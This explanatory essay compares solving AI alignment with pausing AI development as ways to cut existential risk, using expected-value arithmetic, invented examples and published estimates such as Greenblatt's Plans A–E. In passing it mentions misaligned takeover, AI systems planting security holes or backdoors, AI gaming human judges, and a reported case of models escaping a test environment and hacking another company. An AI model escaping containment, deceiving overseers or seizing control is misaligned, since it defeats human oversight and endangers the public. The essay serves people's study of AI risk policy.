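# Solving alignment or pausing for longer: rough estimates of how much each reduces existential risk

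## What the two policies are and how their effects are counted

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Many researchers think advanced AI poses such a risk, and they mostly discuss two remedies. One is to solve alignment, which means learning to build very capable AI systems that reliably pursue what their developers intend. The other is to pause or slow the development of such systems. Some researchers and forum writers have roughly estimated how much each remedy would help. Most of the estimates are personal judgements, and they are hard to compare because people use the same words for different things and often count different quantities.

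The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, repeated in *Existential Risk*, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny could therefore qualify even if it killed no one. Philosophers still dispute the details. For example, Greaves (2023) asks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* whether the definition should be based on lost potential or lost expected value. Someone who counts only deaths will start from a lower estimate of the risk than someone who also counts a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens.

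### Solving alignment

Alignment research is meant mainly to prevent misaligned takeover, in which AI systems seize a large share of power against their developers' intentions, whether or not people die. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith calls this "loss of control" and notes that many systems with different aims could go rogue separately and collectively end up with all the power while still competing with one another, without a single coordinated coup.

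Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for having solved the alignment problem. People have avoided losing control of AI. They have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. They have built superintelligent agents, and they can safely get those agents to do the useful work they are capable of. These conditions describe an outcome, which alignment research may fail to bring about.

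The standard is also fairly modest. A developer could meet it and still see a catastrophe, for instance because a less careful rival has already released a rogue system. So some takeover risk can remain after alignment is solved. So can what Michael Dickens, in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, calls post-alignment problems: misuse, malevolent rulers, moral error and other dangers that exist even when AI does what its controllers want.

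Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from "avoiding" it, which means not building superintelligent agents at all. The world is avoiding the problem now, and a pause would prolong that.

### Pauses, slowdowns and delay

A pause temporarily stops increases in the general capability of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A slowdown lets capability grow, but more slowly. Delay is how long either one postpones superintelligence.

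People have used "pause" to mean different policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes several types. A simple pause lasts for a fixed period of about six months. Thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for one, but the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend it. A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leading developers' head start. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have a working oversight agency, and a total stop might last for decades. David Manheim, one of the debaters, concluded that many opponents of a pause had been arguing against proposals its supporters didn't want.

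Who takes part also matters. One company can "burn a lead", Carlsmith's term in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for spending a head start on safety. OpenAI tried a small, partial pause in 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. No company has a ten-year lead, so governments would have to agree on a ten-year pause and check one another's compliance.

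A pause and the resulting delay can differ in length. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the US and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The delay is ten years, but the halt is shorter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first raise a shared cap on AI capability together, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A pause can also be longer than the delay. If chips keep improving during a halt, developers may catch up quickly once it ends, so a ten-year pause could delay superintelligence by less than ten years.

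### Takeoff and handoff

Much of the argument is about takeoff, the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence. Takeoff could be quick, since the AI systems would be designing their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the end of 2028 as a median date for the full automation of AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview. A timeline is an assumption of this kind about when AI will reach a stated level of capability if nobody intervenes.

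Handoff is the point at which people pass safety research and major decisions to AI systems. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft by Kokotajlo, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. A programmer hands off trust on a small scale by letting an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes unnoticed, and hands off decisions by accepting the AI's design choices with little review. On a large scale, handing off trust means that AI systems could take over the world if they tried, and handing off decisions means that they already determine in practice how society is run.

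Some safety researchers expect to deliberately hand decisions over to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats nearly full deference to AI systems as one of the main strategies for managing AI risk, and recommends deferring to systems only a little more capable than the job requires. A fast takeoff could leave very little time to find out whether those systems can be trusted, which is a large part of why people who want a delay often want it around the time of the handover.

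### Outcomes, efforts and the basic sum

A solution to alignment and a ten-year pause are both outcomes. Funding alignment research and campaigning for a pause are efforts that can fail to achieve them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). This counts as an effort because the signatures did not themselves slow development.

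Comparing the outcome of one policy with an effort to achieve the other doesn't show which policy reduces risk more, even if every claim in the comparison is true. People easily make this mistake, as in "Solving alignment would remove most of the risk, whereas pause campaigners will probably fail" or "a ten-year pause would save us, whereas one more research grant will hardly matter".

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, avoids the mistake by scoring scale (how much good a full solution would do) separately from solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve). Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and has few people working on its root causes, but may be a poor target anyway because many scientists think it very hard to solve.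 The guide gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% cut. Applied to existential risk, that rule becomes:

expected reduction = added chance of reaching the outcome × risk that the outcome removes

The formula comes from averaging the risk over two cases, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the chance that the world reaches the outcome, R₁ the risk if it does, and R₀ the risk if it does not. Overall risk is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, so raising p by Δp lowers overall risk by Δp × (R₀ − R₁).

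To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose existential risk is 30% if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment and 10% if it arrives afterwards, and there is a 40% chance of solving alignment in time without a pause. Overall risk is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

- A research programme raises the chance of a timely solution from 40% to 43%. The expected reduction is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 percentage points.
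- A ten-year pause would bring overall risk down from 22% to 12%, and a campaign raises the chance of such a pause by 2 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points.

Here the research programme reduces risk three times as much as the campaign. Comparing the campaign's 0.2 points with the full 20-point difference between solved and unsolved alignment would make alignment look a hundred times better, which is the mistake described above. The ranking could also easily change. If the campaign had raised the chance of a pause by 7 points instead of 2, it would have reduced risk by 0.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the research programme.

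Published estimates rarely include every number the calculation needs. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that its plan, or something like it, goes ahead at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. A donor would also need to know how much a particular campaign would raise the chance of the plan going ahead, which neither figure measures.

The calculation also assumes that an effort changes only the chance of success, which is not quite right for either policy. Research that falls short of a solution may still make AI systems somewhat safer, which would lower R₀. A campaign that falls short may do damage; Carlsmith worries about backlash and polarisation without any gain in safety, and about restraint that unwisely cedes ground to authoritarian governments. A fuller estimate would add the change in R₀, weighted by the chance that the outcome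 never happens.

### Relative cuts and percentage points

Writers often state a policy's effect as a relative cut, such as a pause that would "halve the risk". Halving a 30% risk removes 15 percentage points, while halving a 4% risk removes 2. Two people can therefore agree that a pause would halve the risk and still differ more than sevenfold on how many percentage points it would remove. Going a decade without the medical benefits of superintelligence is the same loss at either starting risk, so the person who starts at 4% can reasonably refuse a pause that the person who starts at 30% would welcome.

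A policy's effect on existential risk also depends on which risk it halves. If takeover accounts for 20 percentage points of a 30% existential risk, halving the risk of takeover lowers the total to 20%, a cut of one third. Takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, a 30% chance of takeover would mean a 15% chance of extinction by that route.

### Why the gains do not add up

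Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time, and developers who lack the time to make the next generation of AI safe will fail. This holds even if AI systems do most of the alignment work, since they need time too. Much of a pause's value therefore comes from the alignment research it allows, so anyone who credits the full gain to both policies counts part of it twice.

In the invented example, suppose the pause helps only by giving researchers time, and ten more years raise the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 90%. Overall risk then becomes 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%, the figure used earlier.

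| Invented case | Chance of solving alignment in time | Overall risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 40% | 22% | none |
| Ten-year pause | 90% | 12% | 10 points |
| Certain solution, no pause | 100% | 10% | 12 points |
| Certain solution and a pause | 100% | 10% | 12 points |

The two outcomes together still leave a 10% risk, because once a solution is certain, the pause doesn't reduce the risk any further. Adding their separate gains of 10 and 12 points would wrongly imply that no risk remains.

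Efforts to solve alignment and to secure a pause interact differently from the outcomes themselves. If nobody works on alignment during a ten-year pause, the chance of a solution stays at 40% and the pause achieves nothing, so a campaign for a pause is useful only if there is research to protect. It is less clear whether a pause makes a research grant more or less valuable. The remaining chance of failure is lower, but each project has longer to run and, in a plan like the AI Futures Project's, a vast workforce of expert-level AI systems to help. Carlsmith wants significant effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would have the safety community largely give up technical work to promote it.

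In an essay weighing the same two strategies, Alek Westover argues that the point of a pause is to buy time for global coordination and regulation rather than for alignment research, and concedes that a ban on computing power would incapacitate researchers who run experiments on AI models. If Westover is right about the purpose of a pause, its gains overlap less with those from solving alignment. But Westover would ultimately like one cautious organisation to build superhuman AI only when it puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% or lower, and somebody would have to do the alignment work to reduce the chance to that level.

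A pause can also affect risks that alignment research does not. Dickens thinks a pause is the best available answer to post-alignment problems, which AI companies mostly ignore, but doubts that people would use the time well. In the example, a pause that helped with these problems would lower the 10% risk that remains after alignment is solved. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a delay prolongs exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. On that account, delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is large relative to all other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is relatively small.

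### What an estimate needs

To rank the two policies, an estimate has to assume something about each of the following:

- the initial risk, if AI development carries on as it is
- the share of that risk due to misalignment, which limits what a solution could remove
- the rate of safety progress, meaning the proportion by which the risk from launching superintelligence falls in each year of work
- the length and timing of the delay
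- the cost of the delay, including deaths that earlier superintelligence might have prevented and catastrophes from other causes
- the chance that each effort succeeds, and how much extra work would raise it
- the timeline

A short timeline leaves researchers less time before superintelligence arrives, which tends to raise both the initial risk and the value of a delay, but it also leaves governments less time to negotiate that delay.

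## How much risk would remain if alignment were solved

Solving alignment can remove only the risk that comes from misalignment. Let a be the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, and b the chance that something else causes one in a world that has escaped the first kind. The world has to get past both dangers, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Completely solving alignment reduces a to zero and leaves a risk of b. Total risk falls by a × (1 − b), which is somewhat less than a because another danger would still cause a catastrophe in some of the cases where misalignment no longer does.

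Suppose a, the risk from misaligned AI, is 20%. If b, the risk that would remain after solving alignment, is 5%, total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%. Solving alignment would then remove 19 percentage points, about four fifths of the risk. If b is 30%, total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, and solving alignment would remove 14 points, less than a third. So two people who agree on how dangerous misaligned AI is can still disagree about whether solving alignment would make the world mostly safe, because their estimates of b differ.

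### What alignment leaves unsolved

Michael Dickens thinks a lot would be left. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, one of two essays by Dickens on the subject, has a list of eight problems, which Dickens calls incomplete:

- misuse
- AI that ignores the interests of animals
- the welfare of AI systems themselves
- conflicts that cause suffering on a vast scale
- gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any coup
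- permanent mass unemployment
- coups and other concentrations of power
- moral error

Dickens argues that failing at even one of these could make the future catastrophically bad, so solving them one at a time is less useful than it looks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the eight problems has an independent 5% chance of ruining the future. The chance that at least one ruins it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Solving one problem lowers that only to 30%.

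The sum depends heavily on the problems being independent, and they probably aren't. Misuse, coups and malevolent rulers all involve somebody gaining control of very powerful AI, and good rules about who controls it would help with all three. If the eight dangers always occurred together, the total would be 5% rather than 34%. The problems also differ in difficulty and severity. *Alignment is not all you need*, a 2025 post that agrees with Dickens that large problems would remain, treats most misuse as manageable with existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, and with better cybersecurity. Permanent unemployment would be miserable for many people, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to something much worse.

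A pause could in principle reduce both kinds of risk, and Dickens favours a pause for that reason. Carlsmith notes that people can support restraint because they fear concentrated power, whatever they think about alignment. The next table compares a complete solution to alignment with a hypothetical pause that halves one or both kinds of risk.

| Invented case, with a = 20% | Total risk if b = 5% | Total risk if b = 30% |
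|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 24% | 44% |
| Alignment solved | 5% | 30% |
| Pause that halves a only | 14.5% | 37% |
| Pause that halves a and b | 12% | 23.5% |

When b is 30%, the pause that halves both risks reduces total risk more than a perfect solution to alignment would. When b is 5%, or when the pause doesn't reduce b, solving alignment reduces total risk much more. So the case for a pause on these grounds depends on the other risks being large and on the extra time reducing them.

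### Locked-in values or obedient AI

Dickens thinks that aligning superintelligence first and dealing with everything else afterwards would fail, because an aligned superintelligence must either have locked-in values or be corrigible. If its values are locked in, nobody can change them later. A corrigible superintelligence does what its controllers say and lets them change its goals.

If an aligned AI's values are locked in, people have to get moral philosophy right before they build it. If it is corrigible, they can take their time over moral questions, but the first person with access could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would let bad actors do enormous harm. Some people hope for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Dickens replies that this would need an impartial government to protect it, and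 expects the current path to give a few company or government leaders dictatorial control over advanced AI.

One commenter called this a false dichotomy and described a superintelligence that would refuse to help with power grabs but would let its values be changed through a legitimate process, with many parties signing off. It would be corrigible to the process rather than to any one user. Dickens answered that refusing to help with power grabs is itself a locked-in value, and that nobody knows how to specify "no power grabs, but otherwise fully corrigible". Dickens also cited Max Harms, a researcher who argues that pure corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values because narrowly missing it does less damage.

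The commenter seems right that there are more than two options. Many constitutions are hard to amend but not permanently fixed, and a rule about who may change an AI's values could itself be changed by the same process. But the alternative replaces one hard problem with others, because somebody has to define a legitimate process, build an AI that can recognise one, and persuade a company or government to train a system that would refuse its own orders. The commenter did not see this as an argument against slowing down, and supported a pause or a significant slowdown.

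Another commenter argued that the whole list reduces to a struggle for power. A superintelligence that fully shares someone's values would treat animals, AI systems and unemployed people as that person would want on reflection, so the remaining problem is the political one of whose values it has. Dickens accepted much of this but said there was "basically zero chance" that good people would win such a struggle, because the winners are the people who most want power.

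Dickens gives little evidence for a claim that strong. If b were 90% and a were 20%, solving alignment would lower total risk only from 92% to 90%. Alignment would still prevent many deaths, since Dickens allows that rule by the power-hungry might be better than extinction. But anyone who believes that good people will almost certainly lose should care much more about who controls AI than about whether it is aligned.

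### Problems that may take decades

Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, makes a related argument about time. Dai, who worked in cryptography before writing about AI safety, thinks it likely that at least one of the risks other than AI takeover can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Dai gives three examples:

- Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for a very long time.
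- The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists.
- Defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai expects this to take at least several decades, judging by the pace of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

Only the last example has a time estimate, and the second may be unsolvable in any amount of time. That weakens the list as an argument for a pause of ordinary length. If the answers take thirty years to find, a ten-year pause may end too soon. One person replying to Dai pointed out that people have worked on some of these problems for centuries, including the principal–agent problem, which is how to make someone who acts for you act in your interests. Another thought no achievable pause would be nearly long enough. Dai hopes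 that human enhancement could make people more intelligent during a long pause and so speed up the work, but that adds another uncertain technology to the plan.

Dai first made the argument in reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) had urged the effective altruism movement to spend much more effort on problems such as AI welfare, AI persuasion and concentrated power. Dai worried that this would create a group of people whose careers depended on having good solutions, and who would find it hard to admit that the world needed a pause.

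MacAskill objected to the standard of "solving" a problem or making it acceptable, and preferred to ask how much an effort would help. The formula supports this objection. With a at 20%, work that lowers b from 30% to 25% lowers total risk from 44% to 40%, although the problems remain far from solved. MacAskill also listed useful steps that developers could take without a pause: training AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, checking models for hidden backdoors, and agreeing to build AI that obeys the law. MacAskill favours slowing the most rapid period of AI progress, but the two disagree about whether short delays capture much of the benefit of delay.

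Dai's best answer is that people can judge progress on these questions only with their own judgement, and AI systems may find it easier to impress human judges than to make real progress. A government might then wrongly believe that the risk had fallen. This is a serious worry about using AI to do moral philosophy, but a much weaker one about using it to audit models for backdoors, because testers can plant a backdoor and check whether the auditors find it. So MacAskill's case is stronger for preventing coups than for settling what AI systems are owed.

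### Whether aligned AI could solve the rest

A commenter on Dickens's companion essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, took the most optimistic view, arguing that an autonomous superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the other problems and that alignment therefore remains the most important one.

A reply in the same discussion distinguished two meanings of alignment, one in which a superintelligence works out what is ethical and does it, and one in which it does what people want. The commenter's argument works for the first meaning, but nearly all alignment research aims at the second, which is also closer to Carlsmith's four conditions. An AI that does what people want could work out why factory farming is wrong and still help run the farms more efficiently. Dickens makes a similar point about people, noting that factory farming continues even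 though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

Dickens also doubts that developers could train an AI to be good at philosophy, because nobody can reliably grade the best work. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether Kant is better than Hume. An AI would probably become good at AI research before it became good at philosophy, so superintelligence could arrive before AI could help with philosophical problems. Developers could avoid this by building AI of about human level, stopping there, and using it to work on the remaining problems. This would still require a pause, though a later one, and the human-level systems would have to be aligned well enough to trust.

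There are arguments on the other side, some of which Dickens makes. Most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they may waste any extra time. An aligned superintelligence might handle such questions better than people would, even if nobody had asked it to. But AI companies neglect these problems, with only a weak, partial exception at Anthropic in Dickens's view, which makes it harder to assume that anyone will solve them in passing. Early work on them may also be unusually productive because they are so neglected.

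The help from aligned AI is easy to count twice. In the formula, b is the risk in worlds where misalignment has not caused a catastrophe, and many of those worlds contain aligned superintelligence. Someone who expects aligned AI to solve the other problems should therefore start with a low b, and shouldn't lower it again after assuming that alignment is solved. Solving alignment could also raise b in the worlds it saves, if reliable obedience makes coups easier. In the case with 44% total risk, a solution that raised b from 30% to 44% would leave the total risk unchanged.

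### Extinction, takeover and the size of the cap

The share of risk due to misalignment also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Two commenters compared their estimates on *Winning the power to lose*, a 2024 essay by Katja Grace in *world spirit sock stack*. One was apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose signed estimates of deaths after a takeover match the commenter's. The other was apparently Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause. They mention *AI 2027*, so they were writing in 2025 or later.

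The commenter who appears to be Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned takeover at about 30% if transformative AI is built, including takeovers that people survive. The same commenter thought transformative AI was 85% likely within 30 years and guessed that a quarter of takeovers would end in human extinction. Multiplying these (85% × 30% × 25%) gives about a 6% chance of extinction by this route. The commenter who appears to be Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%.

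The two estimates that look furthest apart, 30% and 4%, measure different things. The two people nearly agree on extinction, as the first of them pointed out, and mainly disagree about how bad a takeover would be if people survived it.

Greenblatt explains the one-in-four figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which defines takeover more strictly, as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power by means other than trades they largely honour. Extinction means every human is dead within 300 years as a result. The dead include people whom an AI alters against their will into someone very different, but not people who choose to have their minds uploaded.

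Greenblatt argues that an AI expanding its industry across space might lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing people, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that such a preference exists and suffices. The estimated risk of extinction is roughly 25%, made up of about 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from an AI that actively wants to kill people, and 5% from the takeover itself if expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt expects about half of people to die on average, and calls the subject very speculative.

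*John Clark Levin's Shortform* gave different estimates in 2026. Levin puts 29% on extinction or a few humans kept in zoo-like conditions, 8% on superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on it killing fewer than 1%. These chances aren't conditional on a takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, because people would fight back, and an AI would then either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Levin also thinks misaligned AI may behave irrationally, which undermines Greenblatt's argument that sparing people would take few resources. An AI in something like a psychotic episode might not work out what resources that would take.

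For Greenblatt, changing the definition from takeover to extinction cuts a by three quarters. For Levin the cut would be much smaller. It would also shrink b, probably by more, since few of the problems on Dickens's list would kill everyone. The effect on the cap is easiest to see with Greenblatt's apparent figures for a and invented ones for b:

| Definition of catastrophe | a | b (invented) | Total risk | Removed by solving alignment |
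|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 7% | 6 points, about 86% of the risk |
| Any permanent loss, counting every takeover | 25% | 30% | 47.5% | 17.5 points, about 37% of the risk |

Solving alignment removes about three times as many percentage points of risk under the wider definition as under the narrower one, but a much smaller share of the total. Someone who accepts every number in the table can therefore reasonably regard alignment as nearly the whole problem if their concern is human extinction, but not if they are worried about permanent dictatorship or the treatment of AI systems.

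Recent public estimates rarely separate the risk from misalignment from the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. In a 2026 essay, Dickens suggests the chance of extinction is at least 25% on the present path. Because these are estimates of extinction, most of the risk in them may well come from misalignment, but none includes a figure for the rest.

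Older estimates show how much the definition of risk matters. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes forecasts of the chance that AI would at some point cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The median was 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. In the same article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, puts the chance of AI takeover at 22% and gives a much higher chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way. By his estimates, solving alignment would still leave a great deal of risk.

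Some of the field's leaders may now think so too. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not separate misaligned AI from other causes, but 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, while respondents leaned slightly against putting more into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those answers concern where extra resources would help, so they aren't estimates of a and b. One critic also complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their views and had given them memos promoting work on preventing people from seizing power with AI.

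## Estimates of how much risk a delay removes

Most published estimates of what a delay would achieve come from a very small group of people and concern misaligned takeover, the same risk that solving alignment would remove. Ryan Greenblatt published one set of estimates in 2025, appears to have written another in a comment under Katja Grace's essay, and co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, which contains several more. Agreement among the figures is therefore not very surprising or reassuring.

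### Five plans, from ten years to almost nothing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for handling misaligned AI by how much political will they need. More political will gives developers more lead time, which they can use to work on safety before a rival overtakes them. A fifth plan, Plan E, covers the case in which almost nobody tries to address misalignment.

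| Plan | Political will | Lead time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Very large investment in safety, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, aiming for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
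| D | A small team inside a company cares | Little or none | Getting useful research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | None | Almost no safety work, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In 2026, Greenblatt also estimated the risk under the similar plans in *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario for business readers, reports these estimates as about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D. Combining the two sets is a bit unreliable because the definitions changed slightly and AI advanced in the nine months between them, but they are consistent enough to show roughly where the reduction in risk comes from.

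Risk falls from 75% under E to 7% under A, which includes ten years of delay, but most of that drop needs very little delay. Going from E to D removes 30 percentage points and requires only a small team with some computing power that is seriously trying to prevent a takeover. Going from D to C removes another 25 points and takes at most nine months of delay. Going from C to A removes 13 points and adds more than nine years.

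The extra years look better in relative terms. Going from Plan E to Plan D removes 40% of the risk, going from D to C removes 56% of the remaining risk, and the extra years remove 65% of the risk left under C. If the risk fell by the same proportion in each extra year, the rate of safety progress would be about 10% a year.

Even the last 13 points aren't entirely due to time. Governments that cooperate closely enough for Plan A must already take the danger seriously, and they would probably spend more on safety and make fewer careless decisions however long they had. If careless companies were halted for ten years and then carried on as before, there is no reason to think the risk would be near 7%. The shorter plans also depend on competence. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a safety roadmap for Plan C, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that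 its leaders would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. His estimates support this, because if the world is heading for Plan E, the risk can be lowered a lot without a treaty, whereas a ten-year delay would lower the risk under Plan C by only about 13 percentage points.

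### The argument for two years

The commenter who appears to be Greenblatt wrote under Grace's essay that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of misaligned takeover "by around 1⁄2 or maybe 1⁄3". Read literally, this would lower the commenter's 30% risk estimate to 15% or 20%, a reduction of 10 to 15 percentage points. People sometimes write "by 1⁄3" when they mean a cut *to* one third, which would lower the risk to 10%. The literal reading is more likely because the same comment later uses "a ~1/40th reduction in takeover risk" for a cut of one fortieth.

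The commenter had in mind a fairly narrow pause, which would begin at about the point when AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety and would stop only increases in general capability. Companies could still sell and apply AI, and perhaps make their systems cheaper and faster. Governments would slow development only as much as needed to leave at least two and a half years between AI that matches human AI researchers and AI that is vastly superhuman. They would not slow it at all if the gap was going to be longer anyway, or if researchers already had a robust solution to alignment.

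The argument starts from the expectation that takeoff will last less than a year, and possibly less than four months. People would then have only a few months between building AI systems good enough to take over safety research and having to hand it over to them. In that time, they would see very little of how such systems behave when trusted with open-ended work that no person can check. By default, only 3–20% of the effort in those months would go into safety.

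The commenter assumes that 7% of effort typically goes to safety, and compares a few months at that share with two years at about 70%. The second option has roughly ten times as much time and ten times the share of effort, so roughly a hundred times as much safety work. Earlier safety research would also help, but it might not apply to the new systems, and AI would have sped it up less.

The factor of a hundred is very rough. If the default period is four months, adding two years makes it seven times as long. If the pause also raises the share from 20% to 70%, a 3.5-fold increase, it would allow about 25 times as much work. If the share instead rises from 3% to 70% and the period becomes ten times as long, the pause would allow more than 230 times as much.

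Still, the argument does not require high returns. A hundredfold increase in safety work is between six and seven doublings, so each doubling would have to cut the risk by about 10% to halve it overall, or by about 6% to reduce it by a third. If safety work increased only 25-fold, each doubling would have to cut the risk by about 14% to halve it. These returns are plausible for a field that is still small, though nobody has measured them.

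A bigger problem is that the multiplication treats time and effort as interchangeable. Some research has to happen in order, because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one is finished. Ten times as long is much more useful for that work than ten times as many researchers. Other research is limited by people and computing power, and companies could do far more of it without a pause. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested, among other tentative ideas for US regulation, that companies might have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety work. Hamamoto gives 25% as the example. Starting from 7%, that would be more than a threefold increase without a pause.

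The argument also covers only worlds with a fast takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a fast takeoff is 60%, and that the risk of AI takeover is 40% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slower. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. A pause that halves the risk only when takeoff is fast lowers the overall risk to 18%, a cut of two fifths.

### Whether research can continue during a pause

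The commenter who appears to be Matthew Barnett doubted that a one-year pause would do much to reduce a 4% risk of extinction. In this view, good safety research depends on developers releasing systems, people using them in real work, and researchers learning from the problems that appear. A pause would interrupt this feedback loop, so little useful research would get done.

This is a strong objection to stopping all AI development and deployment, but a weaker one to the pause described above, which would let businesses keep finding new uses for AI. The commenter who appears to be Greenblatt also pointed out that a fast takeoff would break the feedback loop even without a pause. If systems improve drastically every few months, researchers can't learn much from how last year's models behaved in offices and hospitals.

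Barnett's apparent objection still applies to problems that arise only above the capability level at which AI is paused. Two years of studying AI that is about as capable as human experts may reveal little about how vastly superhuman AI would behave. This is less serious if the paused systems can do most of the remaining research themselves, which is why defenders of the pause care so much about its timing.

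The two commenters also disagreed about power. The one who appears to be Barnett worried that an international body able to enforce a pause would leave the world less free and less dynamic. The other replied that a fast takeoff would concentrate power anyway, because the rest of society would have no time to notice and respond, and coups using AI would be easier. A deal to slow down might even spread power, the second commenter argued, since more countries and more people would have a say in overseeing development. If so, a pause also lowers some of the risk that would remain after alignment is solved, and an estimate of takeover risk alone understates the pause's value, whereas it overstates that value if Barnett's apparent view is right.

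### Adding points or multiplying the risk

Someone who accepts that a delay would help still has to decide how to apply the benefit to their own starting estimate. This problem came up in an online discussion of whether the public would accept a ten-year pause. One participant suggested that many people might make the sacrifice if they knew it would improve the odds of survival by 25%. Another asked what that meant, and put the chance of survival at about 1% if companies simply scale up current methods and perhaps 50% if people took the time to work out how to align an AI before switching it on.

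The first person agreed that multiplying probabilities is usually better than adding to them. But they thought so little alignment research had been done that ten more years might add 25 percentage points to the chance of survival, taking it "from 1% to 26% or 50% to 75%".

Those two improvements each add 25 percentage points to the chance of survival. Going from 1% to 26% makes survival 26 times as likely and reduces the risk by about a quarter, while going from 50% to 75% makes survival one and a half times as likely and halves the risk. The next table applies four simple rules, each of which turns a 50% chance of survival into 75%, to other starting estimates. The last column corresponds to a 4% risk.

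| What ten extra years do | Starting from a 1% chance of survival | Starting from 50% | Starting from 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 25 points | 26% | 75% | impossible |
| Multiply the chance of survival by 1.5 | 1.5% | 75% | impossible |
| Halve the risk | 50.5% | 75% | 98% |
| Triple the odds of survival | 3% | 75% | almost 99% |

If someone who puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe near 50% estimates the benefit of a ten-year delay, a pessimist can learn almost nothing from that estimate without a rule for adjusting it to a different starting probability. For someone who starts at 1%, the same delay could be nearly worthless or the best policy available.

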